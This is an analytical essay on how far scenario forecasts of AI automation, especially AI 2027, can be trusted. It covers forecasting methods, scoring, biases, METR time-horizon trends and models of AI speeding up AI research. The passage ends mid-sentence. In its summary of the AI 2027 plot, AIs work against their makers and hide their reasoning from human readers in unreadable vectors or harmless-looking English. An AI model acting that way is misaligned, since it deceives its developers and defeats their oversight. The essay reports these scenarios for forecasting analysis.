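# How reliable are scenario forecasts of AI-driven automation for the late 2020s and early 2030s?

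## What a scenario forecast is and what it would mean for one to be reliable

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story that its authors offer as a likely course of events. The best-known example about artificial intelligence (AI) is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, which narrates the next few years in instalments of a few months each. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the story, AI agents take over programming at a leading AI company, then take over its research, and within about a year become far better than the best people at every kind of mental work. Robots then build up rapidly. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them readable, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that in the story AI has automated most of the economy by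 about 2029.

How much should a reader believe a scenario when deciding, for example, whether to pursue a degree or build a factory with a thirty-year life?

Most scenarios of this kind follow the same sequence. AI first learns to write computer code well. Because AI research consists largely of code and experiments, better coding tools speed it up. In one scenario, the leading company improves its algorithms 50% faster by early 2026 than it would without AI help. AI then takes over the rest of the research, and progress keeps accelerating as each generation of systems helps to build the next. The resulting systems turn to engineering and design chips, machines and factories. Finally, robots build more robots, and production grows without waiting for human workers, which forecasters call an industrial explosion. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about that scenario, co-author Eli Lifland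 placed the explosion in AI ability in 2027 and the industrial one in 2028. Good evidence for the early steps is not yet evidence for the later ones, because software costs almost nothing to copy, while robots and factories require motors, metal and electricity.

### Three uses of scenarios

People write scenarios for different reasons, and the reason determines whether it makes sense to ask if one came true. *AI 2027* was written for one of the less common reasons. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what can happen, what will happen, or how to reach a chosen target.

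The oldest tradition deals with what can happen. SRI's *Scenario planning* traces the method to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at RAND, the American policy research organisation. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) defined scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation, such as a war. He thought they corrected "carry-over" thinking, the habit of picturing the year 2000 as 1965 with small changes, and made analysts deal with details they could skip in an abstract argument. Some critics objected that such stories might have no connection with reality. Kahn answered that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that even an unrealistic one can help a discussion, if only by showing why the possibility is unrealistic. On those terms, events can show that a scenario was unhelpful but cannot refute it.

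The oil company Shell took up Kahn's method around 1970, and in its work planning is harder to separate from prediction. Pierre Wack, who ran the work with Edward Newland, had given up on finding a single correct projection. But Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, also held that past events have already determined some of the future. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that the effects will reach Benares about a week later. Wack called such outcomes predetermined elements, and his team looked for them in the oil market. The planners compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend the revenue, and found no country with plenty of both. The countries with the most oil to sell therefore had little reason to pump as much as importers expected to buy.

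In September 1972 the team gave Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three of them had an oil supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The actual disruption came earlier, in the autumn of 1973. The other three scenarios had enough oil, but one of these needed three "miracles" at once, which was meant to show managers how much they took for granted in their ordinary business plans.

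Shell's scenario planning contained a forecast, even though prediction was not its purpose. Wack's team regarded a disruption as the most likely outcome in 1972 and as certain by 1973, but admitted that it did not know how soon the disruption would come or how high prices would go. According to a history of the method in Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future", which describes its purpose more accurately than its contents.

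Governments still use scenarios as Kahn did. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five "plausible and stretching" futures against which officials can test their policies. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that policymakers treat AI forecasts in much the same way. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This advice is sensible up to a point, but a ministry with a limited budget needs some view of how likely each scenario is to decide which to prepare for first. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that trends in computing power and investment have predictive value.

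*AI 2027* is meant to predict what will happen. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the foreword. In its *Footnotes* to the scenario, AI Futures Project says that it does not hope for a self-fulfilling prophecy and would prefer that the events not occur. However, Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely only on the most important points, then filled in details that it knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story acquire. Vaguer statements would have been safer but, in his view, less useful.

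Lifland also pointed out that a story built by choosing the most likely event at each step can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose each month carries a 3% chance of some wild event. An author who always picks the likeliest outcome will write five years of calm, yet the chance of at least one wild event in those sixty months is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%, if the months are independent. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that all of *AI 2027* come true, or to place as much confidence in the whole story as its main line might deserve.

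The scenario also has two endings. In the first, the companies keep racing. The team wrote this ending without aiming for any particular outcome and considered it the more likely of the two. In the second, the companies slow down. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the writers of this ending were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult starting point, so it is partly an answer to the remaining question of how to reach a chosen target.

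The same group, AI Futures Project, later wrote a whole scenario of that type. It calls *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability, until 2040. If no such agreement appears, the group will not have made a forecasting error, because it never predicted one. But the plan does contain a forecast that superintelligence in the story would have arrived in 2030 without the governments' intervention, and readers can judge the group on its reasons for that date.

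### Dates as probabilities

A timeline forecasts when a named capability or event will arrive. A useful timeline gives a probability for each year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives timelines for a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

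| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The middle column of dates gives the medians, the dates by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely year. In forecasts like these it usually comes before the median, because probability is concentrated in the near years and spread thinly over many later ones. Lifland puts half of his probability before 2030 and a tenth after October 2070. The three colleagues nearly agree on how early the milestone might come, but their estimates of how late it might come differ by forty years.

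Confusing the mode with the median has already misled newspaper readers. The year in the title *AI 2027* was roughly the authors' mode for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the cognitive work people do. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Kokotajlo's median did move later between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027 made the change look about a year larger.

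A forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term, because definitions differ. The AI Futures Project means AI that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar, "most economically valuable work". Wording also affects the dates researchers give. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap is substantive, since automating labour requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, but Sarma and colleagues, who discuss the survey, also attribute much of it to how the question was framed.

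Takeoff is the period from AI automating its own research to AI far above human ability. Its length is a separate forecast from its start date. Two forecasters can agree on when takeoff starts while one expects it to last a year and the other fifteen. In *AI 2027* it lasts roughly a year, and the scenario's dates for robots and economic change depend on that length as much as on the start date.

### Scoring a forecast

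Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade a forecast when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a measure that forecasters of every kind now use. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecaster who says 90%:

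- the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- the event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower scores are better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, and more confident forecasts do better than that only if they are mostly right.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. A base rate is how often forecasts or events of the same kind came true in the past. In a worked example by Kolassa, 30 of 64 forecasts came true. Nine of the twelve events given a 75% chance happened, which is perfect calibration, but so did two of the eight given a 0% chance. The overall Brier score is 0.199. A forecaster who knew only the base rate and gave every event a 30 in 64 chance would have scored 0.249,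 which is worse. The forecasts therefore improved on the base rate, though by less than their most confident probabilities might suggest.

Applying this to a scenario takes care because a story gives dates but seldom attaches probabilities to them. Suppose a forecaster names 2027 as the most likely year for an event but gives it only a 20% chance. If the event doesn't happen that year, the penalty is only 0.04. If it does, the penalty is 0.64, even though the headline date looks right. One hit or miss on a headline date is therefore very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Telling skill from luck requires many claims with probabilities stated beforehand.

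### Direction, order, dates and economic effect

Four things in a scenario can be right or wrong independently, and its reliability has to be judged on each.

The direction of change is the easiest part of a scenario forecast to get right. Shell's planners, for example, correctly foresaw an oil supply disruption. But a forecast should get less credit for the direction if many others expected the same thing. By 2025, it took no special insight to predict that AI would get better at writing code.

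The order of events in a scenario matters because it reflects the causal argument. In *AI 2027*, automated research comes first and leads to the robot build-up. If capable robots spread widely while AI was still poor at research, the forecast for robots might come true even though the reasoning behind it was wrong, and readers would have no grounds for trusting the next step. This is possible because, as Sarma and colleagues note, AI may stay exceptional in some domains while struggling in others. Skills that arrive together in a scenario could then arrive years apart.

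Dates are the easiest part of a scenario to get wrong. The Shell team was off by about two years on an event it thought inevitable. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that progress was at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would mean that events happen in the same order but later than the scenario says.

The effect on the economy is the hardest of the four to infer from the others. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when productivity or employment measurably changes. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. That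 delay came after adoption had begun, so a similar one could occur with AI even if software spreads faster, which is the usual objection. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that number measures deployment, not output. A stronger objection, which Sarma and colleagues also raise, is that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment and so shorten the wait. No earlier technology could do that, so we can't tell from the history of electricity whether AI will.

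Different readers need different parts of a scenario to be right. An agency that protects AI companies from theft can act on a scenario that gets only the direction of change and the order of events right. Similarly, some of Shell's managers began preparing in 1972 for a shock whose date they had wrong. A college deciding which trades to teach needs the dates and the economic effect to be right, and errors in those could badly mislead it even if the rest of the scenario was correct.

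## How a scenario such as AI 2027 is written and how to list its claims

A reader who relies on only some parts of a scenario has to separate them from the rest of the story. It helps to know which passages of *AI 2027* extend measured trends and which are there because a story needs specific events.

### From first draft to published story

Work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with a first draft by Lifland. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their procedure as repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They started from the present and wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. Writing in this order forces them to give each event a cause in an earlier chapter, but it also means that a mistake in an early chapter affects everything after it.

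Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 relies heavily on extrapolating trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. From 2027, AI in the story speeds up AI research enough to push progress above those trends, and the authors say their forecast is much less grounded from there on. Over that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. The authors called this pace roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. The same progress might therefore take ten weeks, or last until the end of 2031.

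Extrapolating trends can't predict what a president or a company board would do, so Kokotajlo and colleagues used about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. They also collected comments from more than 100 people. A game can reveal a move that the writers hadn't considered. But the players are guessing too, and 25 games are far too few to show how often real officials would make the same choice. By the autumn of 2027 in the story, the writers are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than any person, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

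The two endings diverge in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers. In the "race" ending they vote 6–4 to continue, and in the "slowdown" ending they hold back. Lifland told AXRP that the team feared a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. He also said they tried for some time to write a realistic slowdown that would end well even if a pause of two or three months were too short to make the AIs safe, but they couldn't. The hopeful ending therefore depends on a good deal of luck. For readers interested in automation, it matters more that both endings share every chapter up to October 2027, so the scenario has no branch in which AI hasn't automated research by then.

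Alongside the story, the team published supporting forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals of AIs. According to Lifland, the team wrote the story only partly from calculations it had already done. The computing forecast came early and went more or less straight into the text. For the AIs' goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and put the most likely one in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. They influenced the spacing between milestones, but otherwise mainly explained reasoning the team had already used. Their agreement with the story's dates is therefore weaker support for those dates than if the team had finished the forecasts first.

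### Taking a few months apart

To judge a scenario like this, a reader can first split each passage into claims that could be true or false separately, and note each claim's date and who could observe it. The reader can then cross out one claim at a time and check whether any later event no longer has a cause. This shows which claims the later events depend on and which only add detail.

The table does this for the chapters from late 2026 to March 2027. In the story, OpenBrain is the fictional leading American company, Agent-1, Agent-2 and Agent-3 are its successive AIs, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival.

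| Claim | Date in the story | Who could check it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock market rises 30% in a year | End of 2026 | Anyone | Almost nothing: decoration |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Anyone | The number is decoration, but public hostility matters in October 2027 |
| The US Department of Defense hires OpenBrain directly | Late 2026 | Anyone, since the contract is public | An expanded contract later sets up the committee that votes |
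| Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's algorithmic progress | January 2027 | OpenBrain | The breakthroughs of March and the rest of the takeoff |
| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | OpenBrain and the two governments | DeepCent stays close behind, which is the main argument against slowing down |
| Agent-3 reasons in a form people can't read | March 2027 | OpenBrain | Its successor can hide what it is doing |
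| Agent-3 codes better than the best human, quickly and cheaply | March 2027 | OpenBrain | Automated research, then superintelligence in December |

Most of the claims that anyone can check are among the least important. A reader could use news reports to check the share prices and the protest, and find the scenario accurate on both, without learning anything about the takeoff. The takeoff and the race depend on four claims about events inside a company that, in the story, does not release its best systems.

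Some claims have to be divided further. AI 2027 gives the defence contract a particular legal form, but the authors explain in a note that they were "not at all confident" about that form and chose it for concreteness. The scenario needs some contract, because the government uses it to gain a say over the company, but the contract could take another form.

The claim to list about unreadable reasoning is that people can't follow the AI's reasoning, whatever technique makes it unreadable. Many AI models work through a problem in text that people can read. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back into itself, which carry far more information than words but mean nothing to a human reader. In an appendix, AI 2027 considers what happens if this technique doesn't catch on. AIs might come to think in an artificial language, or in English that training has taught them to keep harmless-looking,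 and the plot would still work. If they still reasoned in honest English, people would notice their bad intentions much more easily, and the appendix acknowledges that the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

Recording how the scenario defines its terms matters just as much. When Agent-2 "triples" algorithmic progress, OpenBrain makes as much of it in one week as it would have made in three weeks without AI. This multiplier covers only better methods, which AI 2027 credits with about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in the same way. In March, Agent-3 raises the multiplier to four, which AI 2027 translates into only about a doubling of overall progress, so listing the claim as "AI progress quadruples" would misstate it.

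### Why the title was earlier than the medians

The year in the scenario's title has caused more confusion than any other date in it. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, according to the AI Futures Project, and Lifland's median at publication was 2031. The team kept the 2027 timeline. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that changing it "would be annoying" and that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year.

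Some invented numbers show how a forecast's mode can come three years before its median:

| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 25% |
| 2028 | 13% | 38% |
| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| All later years together | 44% | – |

2027 is the mode, the most likely single year, provided the chance keeps falling after 2030. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving the event only a 25% chance of happening by the end of that year.

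Alexander told readers at the launch that several team members, himself included, had median forecasts later than the scenario's dates. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about a fifth of possible futures would move as fast or faster. The AI Futures Project later complained that articles in the Guardian and the Daily Mirror, among others, implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, but it admitted that it had not displayed its medians very prominently. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction to clarify the difference between the scenario and their medians. A title with a year in it invites the newspapers' mistake, and Lifland now thinks the title was one reason people fixed on the date.

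Asking what would happen next can also make a story move too quickly. Suppose a story has four stages, each with a 50% chance of lasting three months, a 30% chance of lasting six and a 20% chance of lasting twelve. Three months is the most likely length for every stage, so an author who always chooses the most likely length will finish the story in a year. If the stages are independent, the chance that all four go that quickly is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the median for the whole story is 21 months. The *AI 2027* team partly avoided this problem by checking the length of the takeoff against a median guess for the whole process. Readers of other scenarios should check whether their authors did the same.

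### Why detail persuades

Each detail added to a scenario is one more thing that could turn out to be wrong. The probability that two events A and B both happen cannot be greater than the probability that A happens, because A happens whenever both do. People often judge the combination to be more likely than A alone, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many of them users of scenarios (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14%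 for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

Estimates of the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption also rose, from 0.22% to 0.36%, when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 students, the estimate was 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake. Each addition supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgement raises the second. *AI 2027* gives a cause for nearly everything in it, which helps readers check the argument but also makes the whole scenario seem more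 probable than it is.

The forecasters in Istanbul may have been reasonable, since no one person gave both answers. The first group may not have thought of Poland, and the second group, once reminded of it, may have been right to give a higher estimate. If so, the detail helped the second group consider a possibility that the first had missed, which is what scenario writers hope detail will do. But this defence can't explain another of the experiments, in which 142 students compared two statements side by side. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, 85% of them judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

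It is harder to say how common the mistake is outside such experiments. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke it and warned that the results did not measure its frequency. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) repeated the Linda experiment but offered small incentives and let people consult each other, and far fewer of them made the mistake.

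Asking for counts instead of percentages also helps. In one of the 1983 problems, students estimated what percentage of a sample of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. Of these students, 65% gave the second, narrower group the higher number. The share fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first. A reader can apply the same method to a scenario by estimating in how many of 100 possible futures a company automates coding by March 2027, and in how many of *those* China has also stolen the company's best model.

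Tversky and Kahneman describe a further, less well-known bias, in which thinking in scenarios favours a chain of likely steps, such as a plan going well, over an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A war over Taiwan, a shortage of electricity, a collapse in funding or a technique that stops working could each delay AI, but none makes a compelling main plot. Yet if there were ten independent obstacles with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 40%.

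### Seven steps at 80%

Critics of detailed forecasts often apply the conjunction rule by multiplying probabilities. If a story needs seven independent events to happen, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all seven is 0.8⁷, or 21%. At 90% each it is 48%, and at 70% it is 8%. *AI 2027* has more than seven events, so by this calculation the whole story is very improbable.

The usual reply is that the steps are correlated. Lifland made a version of it to AXRP. If AI companies manage to automate coding within a year, this is a sign that the job took less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, and the later steps to superintelligence will probably take less too. An example shows how much this can matter. Imagine a 75% chance that AI progress is easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance of happening on time, and a 25% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 35%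 chance. Averaged over both cases, every step still has an 80% chance. But the chance of all seven is now

0.75 × 0.95⁷ + 0.25 × 0.35⁷ ≈ 52%.

The reply is mathematically sound, with two limits. First, it works only if 80% was the chance of each step considered by itself. If a forecaster meant 80% *given that all the earlier steps have happened*, the number already includes the correlation, and 21% is correct. Second, the steps need a common cause. The difficulty of AI research plausibly links automated coding, automated research and superintelligence. It has much less to do with whether Chinese spies succeed or how ten committee members vote, and rapid progress might even frighten some members into voting to stop. A common cause also makes the steps more likely to fail together, so if coding turns out to be hard to automate, the later dates in the story will probably be wrong as well.

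Another reply is that the same outcome can come about in different ways. China could stay close to the leading American company through theft, but also through its own research or smuggled chips. If each of these independently had a 40% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A specific detail in a scenario can therefore be unlikely even when the general claim it illustrates is likely.

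This argument is fair, but it gives a generous reader too much freedom to decide what the story claimed. In the story, new security rules in 2027 push people sympathetic to AI safety out of OpenBrain. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecaster who had contributed to the timelines supplement compared this with the US defence secretary's decision in February 2026 to label the whole of Anthropic, an AI company known for its concern with safety, a "supply chain risk". (A judge later blocked the label.) The comparison fits if the claim is that the government comes to treat safety commitments as disloyalty, but not if it is that a leading company's employees lose their jobs over their views. The forecaster chose the comparison after the event and acknowledged that it is hard to evaluate a story for accuracy. A reader can avoid choosing an interpretation to fit events by writing down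 the general version of each claim, and what would count against it, before the date arrives.

A scenario can also be typical without being exactly right. Any particular record of 100 fair coin tosses has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰, yet a record with about 50 heads is an excellent guide to what 100 tosses look like. The speed of events in *AI 2027* was not typical even of what its authors believed, since they put most of their probability on later dates. The scenario may also be too orderly, as Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more wild events. It is more plausibly typical in the order of events, where automated coding leads to automated research and then to everything else. But that order comes from the authors' own theory of how AI develops, so the story can't count as evidence for it.

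Multiplying the chances of the steps therefore makes the exact sequence very unlikely, with the theft in February, the superhuman coder in March, the vote in October and superintelligence by December. The general outcome can be much more probable than any one story about it, because AI could far surpass human ability by the early 2030s without any theft or vote. Judging whether it *is* probable requires evidence about AI research from outside the story. Some outcomes, though, require certain steps however they come about. Robots can't take over most factory work by 2030 unless someone designs capable ones, builds them in very large numbers and finds the power and materials to run them. A reader estimating the chance of that outcome can leave out the theft and the vote, but still has to multiply the chances of the steps that remain.

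## Checking the software side: AI that speeds up AI research

The first step to check is AI taking over AI research. Forecasters usually estimate when this would happen by extending a trend in what AI can do, then adding a feedback loop in which better AI makes the trend steeper. Both parts can be written as short equations, so anyone can test how much the predicted date changes when the inputs change.

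### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Most forecasters extend a trend reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, proposed measuring a model by its time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. The best models then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

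METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. After checking the runs for cheating, METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

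P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k)

T is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls off, and H is the horizon. When T equals H, the chance of success is one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so the odds on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

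METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, but the best models soon exceeded the range of the larger set too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The set had few very long tasks, and for many of them METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. METR later warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. The best public models reached 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The new tasks extend the range, but most of their human times are also estimates, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026)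 notes.

### From a trend to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months. To find when it reaches some target, divide the target by H₀, count how many doublings that ratio contains, and multiply by d. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times 27 hours. Since 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128, that is a little over six doublings, or 6.2 to be more exact.

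| Target horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Months at d = 3.6 | Months at d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 | 81 |

Counting from November 2026, AI reaches a work-year in the autumn of 2028 at the pace of the last couple of years, and in the summer of 2030 at the pace since 2019. Both dates follow from the same measurements. The disagreement is over which period is the better guide to the next few years.

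Errors in today's horizon matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the work-year date by about four months at the recent pace. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

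The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer for people. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This probably made progress look too fast while models were passing through that range. Outside that range, the relation between length and difficulty is close to the straight line METR assumes, so the finding casts more doubt on the earlier part of the trend than on the recent part.

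### Why no horizon clearly means full automation

The choice of target is a bigger problem than the starting point. A work-year is a convenient round figure, and nothing in particular happens when a model passes it. METR gives several reasons why a long horizon doesn't amount to automating a job. The people it times are new to each task, as a new contractor would be, and an employee who knew the code would be quicker. The tasks are mostly in software and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

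On the other hand, a company may not need AI that can do a year's work in one go. Managers already divide long projects into pieces of a week or two, and if AI could do the dividing too, a fairly short horizon might be enough to automate a great deal. So the error could run in either direction. Lifland and colleagues concede they don't know which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

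Data from inside AI companies suggest a wide gap between test tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work their own staff gave to AI with estimates on METR's scale for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons for staff work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. According to Faisal, the horizons for staff work were only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

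Such low numbers are hard to interpret because some requests from employees may be impossible or badly described, whatever their length. If 15% are, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon could be tiny even if it were good at long tasks. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. A constant share of impossible requests wouldn't obviously explain that. The slow growth could still be misleading if staff hand over harder work as the models improve, which seems likely. But anyone who treats METR's trend as a forecast of automated research has to explain Naam's comparison.

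### The feedback loop

So far AI research has been something that happens in the background and keeps the trend going. In the scenarios, AI starts to do that research. Let S stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much ability a company can get from a given number of chips, and let L stand for research labour. Forecasters borrow an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

growth rate of S ∝ L^λ × S^(−β)

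The growth rate is the percentage improvement per month. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. If λ is lower, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they partly duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the easy improvements run out.

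As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI supplies the labour, better software also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more of them. In the simplest version L grows in proportion to S. Substituting S for L gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next come sooner. If λ is smaller, each improvement makes the next take longer. When they are equal, S grows at a steady rate. The table shows invented examples in which the first doubling of S takes six months.

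| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Third | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Fourth | 2.6 months | 13.8 months |
| All of the first ten | 23 months | 23 years |

In both columns AI does all of the research. After ten doublings the software is about a thousand times as efficient, but one company gets there in two years and the other in more than two decades. It follows that "AI will automate AI research" and "AI progress will explode" are separate claims, and a scenario needs evidence for each. (Taken literally, the first column reaches infinity after 25 months. That only shows that the equation must stop applying at some point.)

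The equation also leaves out computing power. AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips to run them on. One way to include computing power, C, is to make research output proportional to L^α × C^ζ. If C is fixed, only the exponent on labour, α, is left to offset β.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, assumes that labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined exponent on labour and chips. If the exponents add up to 1, a company that suddenly had a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips would produce only 1.7 to 5 times as much research. Under the other common assumption, that labour and chips are complements, research output has a ceiling because past some point extra researchers would have to wait for chips.

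Those who expect a fast takeoff have a reasonable answer to this. Companies keep buying chips and, more importantly, a better researcher chooses better experiments and so learns more from the same computing power. Forecasters call this skill research taste, and AI might eventually have much more of it than people do. The dispute about computing power then depends on how far taste can improve and how much it helps, and there is very little data on either.

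### How forecasting models use the loop

The timelines supplement published with *AI 2027* had its own model, and the blogger titotal went through its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). One of the supplement's methods extended time horizons, and it gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time needed for infinitely many of them is

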